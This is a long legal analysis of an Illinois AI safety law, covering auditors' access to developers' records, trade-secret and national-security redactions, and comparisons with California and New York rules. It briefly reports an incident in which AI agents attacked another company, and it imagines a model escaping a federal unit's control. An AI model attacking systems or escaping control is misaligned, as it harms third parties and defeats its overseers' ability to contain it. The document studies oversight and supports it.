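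A protocol must also relate to one of the grounds in the Act. Birch might have a good security reason to ban notes on how its filters work, but it would struggle to justify banning notes on the date of a board meeting.

A complete ban on notes would be hard to defend, because auditing standards require enough documentation for an experienced outsider to understand what the auditor did. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected auditors to keep some documentation, since it exempted their "work papers" and "notes" from public-records requests if the state obtains them.

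California's AB 1405 could also complicate a ban on keeping documents, because it requires a registered auditor to retain the documentation that supports its results for at least ten years. If that law applies to an Illinois audit, the auditor can't hand everything back at the end. It could perhaps keep its own notes and digital fingerprints of the original files, while the developer stores the originals. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

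A recent investigation gives some idea of how long this kind of work takes, though an Illinois auditor has to cover much more than one incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises trying to understand the incident, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. To get through them all in that time, each researcher would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day, so a protocol that allowed reading but not search software would have made the job close to impossible.

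### Who settles a dispute

The Act has no procedure for disputes over access. The Agency administers the law, but the Act gives it no power to order a developer to open a file for an auditor.

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, which creates no private right of action. A developer faces a penalty if it fails to have an independent audit performed "as required by subsection (d)", and the access rule is part of that subsection. A serious refusal of access could therefore count as failing to have the required audit performed. A judge would decide what access was reasonably necessary, but perhaps long after the auditor needed it. The auditor could sue for breach of contract if the developer had contractually promised access.

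Most disputes will therefore end in negotiation, where the developer has the documents and controls next year's fee. The auditor's main leverage is its power to withhold a clean opinion. Under ordinary auditing standards, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies its opinion, meaning that it states an exception, or gives no opinion. A report with no conclusion on compliance would arguably lack something the Act requires, which gives the developer a reason to provide the missing evidence.

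Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite international and American auditing standards as precedents. But those standards are milder than the phrase suggests. When a record is missing, the auditor generally gives a qualified opinion or no opinion, because they can't tell whether the company complied. The same approach seems right for Illinois, unless there is other evidence that the developer is hiding a violation.

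The attorney general can't act on the refusal without learning of it. The auditor may worry that reporting it would breach its confidentiality terms. The developer's safety staff have more protection, because the Act bars retaliation against employees in certain safety roles who report a violation to the attorney general. For example, an engineer in such a role could report seeing a manager remove files before the auditor arrived.

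Brundage and colleagues also recommend written access agreements, with a quick way to escalate disagreements and an independent mediator. An Illinois contract could, for instance, send a request unanswered after five working days to a senior officer, and after ten to an expert whom both sides chose before the audit began. The expert could read the disputed document and decide whether the auditor needs it. This would cost little compared with a lawsuit, and the auditor would not have to choose between giving in and resigning.

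### What counts as "materials"

The Act doesn't define "materials". The word most naturally means documents and data, which fits the examples about copying and removing them. It is less clear whether it covers several other things an auditor might want.

An interview isn't a material in the ordinary sense, so the auditor probably has no express right to question a particular engineer. But the auditor must assess whether senior staff are actually empowered, and job descriptions are poor evidence of that. Auditing standards also rely on questioning managers. A developer that banned all interviews would probably not get the audit that the Act requires. Offering the head of safety but not the chief executive would be easier to defend, unless the chief executive had overruled a safety decision.

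It is less clear whether the auditor may run tests. A model consists of files, so it is arguably a material, but access to a file doesn't obviously include permission to experiment on it. The answer should depend on what Birch promises in its framework. If Birch promises a particular test result and its records are incomplete, the auditor may have to repeat the test. But if Birch promises only to run a test, its records should usually be enough.

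The case for access is strongest for models that the developer uses only internally. Section 10 covers them too, so an auditor that looked only at released models would miss part of what it has to audit. The developer may consider an unreleased model its most valuable secret, which is a good reason for on-site reading and code names, but the auditor would still need to see the records.

By contrast, the auditor has little reason to take a copy of the model weights. A copy would add a serious risk of theft and very little evidence, because nobody can tell whether a company followed its rules by looking at billions of numbers. The auditor does need the logs of who opened the weight files and a way to confirm that the developer tested the same model it released. It can confirm this by watching the developer compute fingerprints of the tested and released versions and checking that they match.

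Two more cases may surprise developers:

- Birch's lawyers write a memo on whether the missing August test broke the law. The auditor would like to read it, but American law normally protects confidential legal advice, and showing the memo to an auditor could forfeit that protection in a later lawsuit. The Act doesn't mention this protection, and a court would probably want clearer words before deciding that legislators had overridden it. The auditor can still ask for the underlying facts.
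- An outside biology firm ran one of Birch's tests and holds the raw results under a contract that forbids sharing them. The auditor may need the results, but the Act places the duty on the developer, not on the biology firm. Birch should negotiate permission to share the results before it commissions the test, because it could otherwise be unable to prove that it kept its promise.

### Forms of access and what each can show

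Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 sources of information that a company could open to an auditor, from board minutes to the inner workings of a model. For an Illinois audit, there are six practical choices.

| Form of access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and logs | What the developer decided, when, and on what evidence | Whether the records are complete |
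| Interviews | How staff make decisions in practice | Whether they remember correctly and speak freely |
| Use of the released model | How the model and its filters respond to the auditor's questions | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Tests with safeguards removed | What the underlying model can do | Whether the safeguards work in the released version |
| Supervised work on site | Whether sensitive originals match the summaries and public statements | What the staff don't bring out |
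| Secure computing environment | The results of tests on sensitive systems that neither side wants to copy | Whether the method works on the largest systems |

An auditor can test a model's safeguards or its underlying abilities. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the auditor learns something about its safeguards but almost nothing about whether it could give the explanation without them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend giving auditors access to versions with few safeguards when the aim is to measure dangerous abilities.

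Auditors can answer most compliance questions without this level of access. Documents can show whether Birch's board received the results on time. Interviews would help explain why the product team considered the August update too small to test. Running the model without safeguards would help show whether Birch's biology test was too easy, but compliance rarely depends on how hard the test was.

An investigation into why a model misbehaved needs far more access. METR's list, as reported by The Decoder, includes running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data with AI classifiers to see how often similar incidents occurred in training. METR would also like experiments that test how removing part of the training data changes the model's behavior. An Illinois auditor could rarely call such access reasonably necessary, since the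 Act has auditors check whether the developer followed its rules, not what caused the model's behavior.

Secure environments are meant to keep the developer's model from leaking and to hide the auditor's test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, built on PySyft software and chips that isolate the computation, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small systems outside normal production. A locked room and a monitored laptop are more realistic for most of an Illinois audit.

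Company mergers offer another model. Before a merger, companies often let a "clean team" read a rival's secrets on condition that its members stay out of business decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. The same approach could help if one firm audits several AI developers. People who had read Birch's training records would not audit a competitor, at least for a while.

The Illinois protocols protect only the developer's secrets. An auditor working on the developer's laptop may reveal through its searches which problem it has noticed. The auditor would be wise to negotiate some privacy for its own work and to mix the searches that matter with routine ones.

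Even very good access to the records a developer offers won't reveal a record that nobody mentions. To find such records, Brundage and colleagues suggest random samples of logs, comparisons between public and private documents, and an accounting of computing power that could expose an undisclosed training run. A senior officer's signed statement that the auditor has received everything relevant is much weaker evidence, but it is easy to obtain and makes it harder for the developer to explain a missing file later as a misunderstanding.

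### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest recent examples of this kind of access. Anthropic invited the reviews, which assessed arguments about risk rather than compliance with a law, so they are better evidence of what is practical than of what Illinois requires.

For a 2025 review of a report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included an unredacted version of the report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review.

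The next year, METR examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about models that automate research. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a version with five passages that the public couldn't read, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated, and promised another review if any of the changes materially affected its opinions.

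Access then became much deeper. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, while Anthropic kept the authority to require certain redactions. The company explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that one of the resulting studies drew on employee interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data.

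The main limit METR described was on what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

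METR had deep access, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain. An Illinois auditor will find dates and signatures easier to check, but may face the same problem when a framework sets a threshold that is hard to measure.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why an auditor needs the unredacted versions of published documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

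The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was comfortably below two. The difference mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An Illinois auditor who found a similar gap would have to consider whether the public statement was materially misleading and whether the good-faith exemption applied, which someone with only the public version wouldn't know to ask.

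### Stating what the auditor didn't see

AB 1405 requires a registered auditor's report to describe the audit's limitations. According to the final text on CalMatters, these include anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in July 2025 didn't list this requirement among the report's contents, so legislators added it later.

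Illinois requires a description of the audit's methodology and of "the nature of the information reviewed". Readers have to infer from that description what the auditor didn't see.

Suppose Birch's auditor asks for 12 months of deployment logs and receives all but those for June, July and August. A report that lists "deployment logs" among the information reviewed might satisfy the Illinois requirement. In California, the auditor would have to disclose the gap if it was material, and this one clearly was, because it includes the untested August update. A missing log from a test server that nobody used that year probably wouldn't be material.

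California's wording also avoids much of the trouble with "materials". If a developer refuses an interview or won't let the auditor run a model, the auditor must disclose that gap in its access or in the systems available to it, whether or not it had a right to the interview or the model. But AB 1405 doesn't give the auditor a right to see anything. Illinois grants a right of access but has a weaker disclosure rule.

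Licensed accountants may instead follow their own professional standards if the report addresses the same subject matter. The result should be similar, though the accountant may explain any gaps in a qualified opinion instead of a separate list.

The two laws would complement each other if both applied to the same audit. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company but doesn't require anyone to publish it, while Illinois requires the developer to publish its audit report with permitted redactions. The two laws can't both apply to an audit before 2029, and it is unsettled whether California's rules cover Illinois audits at all.

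The Illinois Act does not stop an auditor from adding a statement of limitations in 2028, but a developer's confidentiality terms might. The auditor should therefore settle whether it can add one before signing the contract. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a good model because the auditor agrees to protect the secret but keeps the right to tell readers that information is missing and whether its conclusion depends on that information.

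## What may be redacted as a trade secret

The auditor reads a developer's documents in full, but the public may see only redacted versions. Section 10(g) of the Illinois Act lets a developer redact the documents it publishes under section 10 where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Trade secrets will probably cause the most disputes, because many facts about how a company builds and tests AI could qualify.

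### What a trade secret is

The Illinois Act doesn't define the term, so a court would most naturally turn to the Illinois Trade Secrets Act. California's Civil Code and federal law have their own definitions. Under all three, information is a **trade secret** if it meets two conditions:

1. It has actual or potential economic value because it isn't generally known to others who could profit from it.
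2. Its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The definitions differ slightly. Illinois expressly includes financial data and lists of customers or suppliers. Federal law excludes anything that others could readily find out by proper means, such as examining a product they bought, but California's definition has no such exclusion. If users can get a chatbot to repeat its developer's hidden instructions by asking a few clever questions, the instructions probably aren't a trade secret under federal law. The developer has a better argument in California, at least until somebody posts the instructions online. Illinois requires information to be "sufficiently secret", and its courts consider how easily others could obtain or duplicate it.

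A developer will probably publish one framework for all three states, and would then be wise to redact only what the narrowest applicable definition of a trade secret covers.

Even the narrowest definition of a trade secret covers a lot. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists a model's architecture, training data, computing power, research ideas and "knowledge of what does not work" among the things that could qualify. The fact that a developer is pursuing a particular ability may also be a trade secret. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) adds that companies can more easily claim trade-secret protection for specific details, such as a recipe, than for general descriptions, which reveal less.

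### Information that is merely confidential

Confidential business information is a broader category, and the Illinois Act doesn't define it either. In ordinary use, it means information that a company keeps private, whether or not a competitor could profit from it. For example, Birch, the imaginary developer with the strict framework, might survey its safety staff and learn that 60 percent think release deadlines are too short. Birch would keep this result private, which makes it confidential, but it probably isn't a trade secret because a rival could hardly use it to build a better model.

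The Illinois General Assembly let both categories justify security protocols, but section 10(g) lists only trade secrets as a ground for redaction. Birch could therefore make the auditor read the survey in a locked room, but if the auditor quoted the 60 percent figure in its report, Birch would have no good ground for redacting it.

Birch's lawyers could argue only weakly that the difference is an oversight, because courts usually presume that legislators who use a phrase in one place and leave it out in another did so on purpose. Illinois legislators also know how to protect confidential business information, since the public-records law they amended in the same bill already exempts it under the state's Paint Stewardship Act.

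The trade-secret ground in both Illinois and California covers only "the frontier developer's" secrets, which creates a problem when the information belongs to someone else. Writing about SB 53, Andrea Martinez points out that AI developers often license other companies' proprietary information under non-disclosure agreements, which they must honor while complying with the law.

Suppose an outside biology firm wrote Birch's test questions. If the questions are the firm's trade secret, Birch can probably still redact them, because trade-secret law generally forbids Birch to reveal a secret it promised to keep, and section 10(g) allows redactions to comply with the law. If the questions are confidential only under the contract, that ground for redaction doesn't apply, because a contract isn't a law, and Birch would have to break either the contract or the Act. Before signing, Birch can avoid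 this conflict by insisting on a clause that permits any disclosure the law requires.

### How a redaction works

The developer decides what to redact and doesn't need an official's approval. The Act has no procedure for contesting a redaction before publication, but the attorney general could later sue for a civil penalty if the published document is non-compliant.

A redaction must be "necessary", which the Act also doesn't define. The sensible reading is that a redaction is necessary if publishing the text would reveal the secret and a smaller redaction wouldn't protect it. So if a paragraph of Birch's framework contains one secret number, Birch can black out only the number.

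The developer must also describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, to the extent that the concern behind the redaction permits. Birch might choose either of these labels:

- "Redacted: trade secret."
- "Redacted: two sentences on how Birch chooses its test questions. A competitor could copy the method."

The first label gives a legal ground, but readers learn almost nothing from it about what is missing. The second is much closer to what the Act requires. But a full description can sometimes reveal the secret. For example, if Birch has discovered that an obscure kind of data makes a model much safer, it can't name the data in the label. Hattingh, who reviewed similar clauses in four state bills in 2025, objects that no specific rules define a sufficient justification, so companies have a lot of flexibility.

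Finally, the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The period is longer for an unredacted audit report, which it must keep until five years after a frontier model's deployment ends. Without the original, it would be very hard to prove later that a redaction went too far.

A secret can also end before then. If Birch's chief scientist mentions the redacted number in a podcast, it is no longer secret. The Act doesn't expressly require Birch to restore the number in the framework already on its website, but Birch could no longer call the redaction necessary when it next publishes an updated version.

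Birch writes its own framework and has considerable freedom over how much detail to include, so it can simply leave a secret out instead of redacting it. The redaction rules don't cover omissions, which leave no visible mark and need no justification. The auditor has little to object to unless Birch skips a required topic or the omission makes a statement misleading. The redaction clause therefore matters most for the audit report, which somebody else writes.

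### California and New York

California's SB 53 has a nearly identical redaction clause, with the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to describe and justify redactions, and the same five-year period for keeping the unredacted text. The important difference is that California requires no audit, so nobody outside the company routinely compares the published framework with the unredacted original.

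New York's current law gives developers essentially the same right, though older descriptions can mislead here too. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2025) and Hattingh's 2025 article both cover the bill that New York passed in June 2025, under which state officials could ask for the unredacted safety protocol. Of the four bills Hattingh reviewed, only California's did not give the attorney general such a power.

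### The auditor's check

In Illinois, the auditor can see the unredacted framework and transparency reports, and it audits compliance with the section that contains the redaction rules. It can therefore check whether each redaction was necessary.

Suppose Birch's framework has 14 redactions. For each one, the auditor could search Birch's research papers, job advertisements and conference talks for the same information. It could also check how many employees can open the original file, and ask someone who has worked for a competitor what a rival would do with the passage. It might conclude that nine redactions protect valuable secrets, three hide facts Birch published in a paper last year, and two are borderline.

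The three redactions were unnecessary, but the auditor has to report them only if they amount to a material deviation. Hiding the number of questions in a test probably wouldn't meet that standard, but hiding a sentence that lets Birch skip the test when a release is urgent probably would, because that sentence would change a reader's view of how Birch handles catastrophic risk.

The two doubtful redactions are harder to judge. Companies often learn whether something is a trade secret only when a court decides after hearing evidence from both sides, and the auditor will mostly hear Birch's side. Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer, and with a much broader job, would have the interest or expertise to settle such claims. He was writing about earlier bills in Illinois and Michigan, but his doubt applies equally to the Illinois Act. The auditor can probably catch clear abuses,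 and in doubtful cases it can at least report that it wasn't convinced.

Nobody outside the company has to make this check on the audit report before publication. The developer must publish the report with "appropriate redactions". The better view is that section 10(g) applies in full to these redactions, because the audit report is also a document that the developer publishes to comply with section 10. The sentence after the publication requirement, on officials' access to the report, also refers to the redactions that section 10(g) permits. A developer might still argue that "appropriate" is a looser standard than "necessary", the word used in section 10(g).

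The following year's auditor can review those redactions, because its audit covers whether the developer published the report properly. The report will be about a year old by then, but the review should still discourage the worst abuses, especially if the developer has changed auditors and the new firm has no earlier work to defend.

The first auditor can also make its report harder to redact by keeping trade secrets out of the conclusions. For example, "Birch released one model without the test that its framework requires" contains nothing a competitor could use. The auditor can name the model's training method in an annex, where Birch can redact it without obscuring the finding.

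### Four things a developer might want to hide

**The score at which a model counts as dangerous** is a weak candidate for a trade secret. Suppose Birch switches on its special filters when a model scores more than 60 out of 100 on the biology test. A competitor couldn't use that number to build a better model, and without the questions it couldn't tell how hard it is to score 60. The questions are a much stronger candidate, because experts spent months writing them and a rival could reuse them. Birch should therefore publish the threshold and redact the questions.

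The score of Birch's newest model is harder to classify than the threshold. Rivals could use it to judge how far Birch has come in biology, and, as Hattingh notes, the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability can itself be a trade secret. But the transparency report must summarize the results of Birch's risk assessments. Birch could probably meet that requirement and still protect its trade secret by publishing that the model exceeded the threshold without giving the exact score.

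**The computing power used in training** is the best candidate of the four. Competitors could use the figure to estimate what the model cost and how efficiently Birch trains. Developers keep such figures secret. OpenAI, for example, left training compute out of its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, partly because of competition. Outsiders can often estimate the figure, but an estimate that could be off by a factor of two or three doesn't make the real figure generally known.

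Even so, Birch couldn't redact everything about computing power. The finding about the untested August update depends on the 8 percent of computing power that the update added and the framework's limit of 5 percent. A rival can't calculate the total computing power from those percentages, so Birch doesn't need to redact them. Redacting them would remove the explanation for the most serious finding in the report.

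Some of the information from a failed safety test may be a trade secret. Suppose Birch spent $5 million on a new way of training its model to refuse questions about pathogens, and a test showed that it didn't work. A competitor that learned this could save the $5 million, so the details of the method may well be a trade secret.

Birch should redact the method but publish the fact that the model failed. It wants to hide the failure mainly because customers and officials would be alarmed. Its lawyers could argue that the definition of a trade secret covers information that others could profit from disclosing, and that a rival would advertise the failure. That reading is too broad, because it would make almost any embarrassing fact about a company a trade secret.

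Trade secrets can't always be separated from the information the public needs to judge a safety test. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reverse-engineer from its basic premise. The developer might lawfully redact the whole procedure, and the public could not then judge whether passing the test meant anything. Section 10(g) has no exception for information that people need to understand a catastrophic risk.

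The ban on misleading statements is a partial safeguard against selective redaction. If Birch published five passed tests and redacted a sixth that the model failed, readers could think the model had passed every test. The document might then be materially misleading, even if some of the redacted details were secret.

**The name of the executive responsible for safety** will almost never qualify as a trade secret, because the company's staff and business partners know it and it is often on the company's website. Her name isn't a secret just because a competitor might want to hire her. If she had received threats, Birch might have a case for redacting her name to protect public safety, but it should then leave her job title visible so that readers can see how senior she is.

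### Redactions in 2026

There is little public evidence of how developers have used SB 53's redaction clause. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were struggling with questions such as how to protect their trade secrets. It was published in November 2025, shortly before the law took effect, so it doesn't show what companies later redacted.

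Anthropic's risk reports contain the best-documented redactions of 2026, including an August estimate of how much AI had sped up the company's research. It is unclear whether these count as redactions under SB 53, because Anthropic had committed in its own safety policy to publishing the reports. Either way, they show that a developer can hide important information by redacting very little.

Developers can protect trade secrets without redacting anything by keeping their disclosures general. California's AB 2013, a separate law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data and has no exemption for trade secrets. OpenAI responded with a summary so general that a competitor would learn very little from it. The summary groups the data for all the company's systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users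 and synthetic data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Developers can write their SB 53 frameworks in the same way. A framework with no redactions may be very open or just very vague, so counting redactions would be a poor way to compare companies.

### Can a state force a company to reveal a trade secret?

States exempt trade secrets from disclosure partly to avoid a constitutional challenge. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property.

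Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides so that it could sell them, and a 1978 law allowed the agency to disclose some of that data. The Court held that whether disclosure was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, federal law had promised to keep trade secrets confidential, so Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, and disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Disclosing data submitted after the law changed was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the new terms when it submitted the data.

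The Court left the law standing because Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government, although Hattingh writes that it struck down part of the law. In principle, a government may reveal a trade secret for a public purpose if it compensates the owner, but compensating an AI developer for its most valuable secrets could be ruinously expensive.

Later courts have sometimes protected companies that had received no promise of secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a state law that would have let officials publish tobacco ingredients if doing so might reduce risks to public health. As Hattingh explains, the court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally allowed tobacco companies to keep their ingredients secret.

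Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, is now relying on this line of cases against AB 2013. In December 2025 it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company makes two arguments about its property:

- The law is a "per se" taking, meaning that California is simply appropriating the secrets, much as it might seize land for a road. Hattingh knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for trade secrets.
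- The law is a regulatory taking, meaning that it restricts the property so heavily that California should have to pay. For this, courts weigh the economic harm to the company, the character and public purpose of the law, and whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it made its investment.

The second argument is more conventional, but xAI has to show that a high-level summary would reveal something valuable. A company could disclose that it filters its data without disclosing how. xAI also says it had no reason to expect such a law. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was still new when xAI developed its methods, so xAI couldn't reasonably assume that no disclosure rules would follow.

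In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training-data transparency law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't shown that its own data or methods were more sensitive than its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which made xAI's position harder to defend.

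In the ruling, the judge wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports, but a preliminary injunction requires more than a possibility. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The district court has paused its proceedings, but developers must still publish their summaries.

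A takings claim against the Illinois Act would be much weaker. Developers can redact their trade secrets before publication, and showing a secret to an auditor who has promised confidentiality doesn't end its trade-secret status. Hattingh also expects courts to see a stronger public interest in laws about mass deaths and billion-dollar damage than in one about training data.

xAI's other main argument could cause Illinois more trouble. The company says that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and an exemption for trade secrets doesn't answer that. The research institute LawAI warns that xAI's arguments, if courts accepted them, would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question. The Illinois Act would be exposed for the same reason, since it requires similar publications and a public summary of the audit findings as well.

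By promising in the exemption to protect every trade secret, a state strengthens developers' expectation of secrecy, which could later make a stricter law a taking. Hattingh therefore wants states to add an exception early, so that developers can't use trade secrecy to hide information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. The argument for acting early is good, and Illinois could still do so before the first frameworks are due in 2028. But the exception could provoke a lawsuit even then, because developers have already invested heavily in some of the secrets it would reveal.

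Hattingh's other proposal looks safer. The developer would send the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them. The attorney general could challenge the redactions after giving the developer a chance to respond or suggest another way to inform the public. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow such challenges, and members of the public can petition for them. No company would lose property through a challenge if the attorney general could force publication only of material that was never a trade secret.

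### Auditors' own secrets

Auditors also have trade secrets, such as software for searching a developer's logs. California's two laws on auditors let them protect these secrets in their own filings, though on different terms.

Under the AB 1405 text on CalMatters, an auditor may make "reasonable redactions" to the operating procedure it files with the registry, but only to protect trade secrets as the Civil Code defines them. The auditor doesn't have to describe or justify what it removed. This is unfortunate, because the operating procedure is one of the few documents that could help a developer or a journalist tell a good auditor from a bad one.

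SB 813 is closer to the Illinois rules. An independent verification organization (IVO) must report every year on its standards and methods and on any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. According to the text on GovBuddy, the IVO may make only necessary redactions, must describe and justify them in any published version, and must keep the unredacted originals for five years. The grounds for redaction are the same as in Illinois, except that the trade secrets don't have to be the IVO's own, so it can also redact a client's.

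If one AI developer starts to provide 40 percent of an IVO's income, the IVO might redact the developer's name by claiming that its client list is a trade secret. Client lists sometimes qualify, but the report is supposed to reveal conflicts of interest, so the IVO should at least disclose that a single developer now provides 40 percent of its income.

Under the Illinois Act, the developer publishes the audit report and may redact its own trade secrets. The clause doesn't mention the auditor's trade secrets, and the auditor has no right to redact anything. An auditor that wants to keep its search software secret should therefore describe its methodology without revealing the software.

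## What may be withheld for national security

The Illinois Act also lets a developer withhold information to protect "the national security of the United States", both from documents it publishes and from documents it shows to the auditor.

| Rule | Who applies it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction, section 10(g) | The developer | Removes text from documents that the developer publishes |
| Security protocols, section 10(d)(1) | The developer | Restrict how the auditor handles material |
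| Exclusion of "lawful activity of the federal government", section 5 | The developer, subject to the audit and the courts | Takes some risks out of the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Federal secrecy law | Federal officials and courts | Forbids the developer to share certain material, whatever Illinois requires |

Suppose an intelligence agency uses one of Birch's models. Birch might redact the agency's name from the published audit report. As a security protocol, it might require the auditor to read the contract in a locked office. Under the exclusion, Birch can leave out of its framework the risk that the agency's own lawful operations will cause a disaster. Federal law bars Birch from showing the agency's classified logs to an auditor without a security clearance, and it is the only one of these protections that allows Birch to keep a relevant document from the auditor altogether.

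### A claim that nobody has to confirm

The Illinois General Assembly didn't define national security or require a federal agency to confirm a developer's claim, so an employee of the developer can decide that a sentence is a threat to national security and black it out.

Formal classification is governed by Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, which defines national security as the national defense or foreign relations of the United States. To classify information, an official with classification authority must decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. People with authorized access to the information can challenge its classification and appeal to a panel from several agencies.

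An Illinois court could borrow the federal definition if the attorney general challenged a redaction, but probably long after publication.

Birch could often justify a redaction without citing national security. It could redact instructions for growing a pathogen to protect public safety, and the description of a flaw in its own servers to protect its cybersecurity. The national-security ground matters more when the danger is to someone else's systems, because the cybersecurity ground covers only the developer's own, and it also matters for military facts. If a test showed that Birch's model could locate a secret American radar from public photographs, Birch would have a good reason to redact the method.

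Other claims are much weaker:

- Birch wants to redact the survey of its safety staff because a foreign government could exploit their discontent over release deadlines. If a court accepted that, developers could redact almost any unflattering fact about themselves.
- Birch wants to hide the missing August test because an enemy could learn that the model has untested abilities. Birch can run the test before it publishes the audit report, and the argument then mostly disappears.
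- Birch works for the British military and wants to redact a British secret. The Act protects only the national security "of the United States", so Birch would have to show that publication would harm American defense or foreign relations.

### Lawful activity of the federal government

The federal-activity exclusion removes a kind of risk from the framework, but it doesn't exempt companies with federal contracts or models that an agency uses. Latham & Watkins notes that California and New York have the same exclusion.

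Suppose a federal cyber unit has Birch's model attack a foreign network unsupervised, and the attack spreads to hospitals. If the operation was lawful, the exclusion covers the risk. If someone steals the unit's version of the model and uses it for a similar attack, the risk comes from the theft, so Birch's framework has to address it.

A model that escapes the unit's control is a harder case. The unit was acting lawfully when it ran the model, but the escape wasn't something the government did. It seems better to read the exclusion narrowly, so that it doesn't cover the escape, because otherwise Birch could ignore every loss of control on a federal computer.

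The exclusion covers only "lawful" operations, but an auditor can hardly judge whether a secret operation was lawful. And when Birch leaves a risk out of its framework because of the exclusion, readers see no redaction or explanation.

The exclusion doesn't mention state, local or foreign governments. If the Illinois State Police used the model, Birch would have to consider the catastrophic risks of that use.

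### What an auditor without a clearance can't see

Under the 2009 order, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" to read classified information. A federal agency has to sponsor clearances, which Birch can't issue. The audit firm also generally needs its own clearance to store classified files.

An auditor with a security clearance could still be refused classified information, because federal officials decide who has a need to know. They must determine that the person requires the information for a lawful and authorized governmental function. A private firm's audit under state law might qualify, but Illinois can't require federal officials to accept that it does.

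The Act's access rule has no exception for classified files, but federal law overrides the rule where the two conflict. Section 30 also provides that the Act doesn't relieve anyone of duties under other laws. Birch would therefore have a strong defense if the attorney general sued it for withholding a file that federal law forbade it to share.

This probably matters most for nuclear weapons, because they are one of the catastrophic risks that a framework must cover. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to test whether Anthropic's models reveal dangerous nuclear information. An auditor without the right clearance couldn't read classified questions or answers from such a test, so couldn't judge whether the test was hard enough. The auditor could still check unclassified records of when the test took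 place, which version of the model it covered and what the developer did afterwards.

A developer can't classify its own files by stamping them "national security" or moving them to a secure network. The 2009 order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. Most of Birch's test results fit none of these categories. Information about nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it even when a private company produces it.

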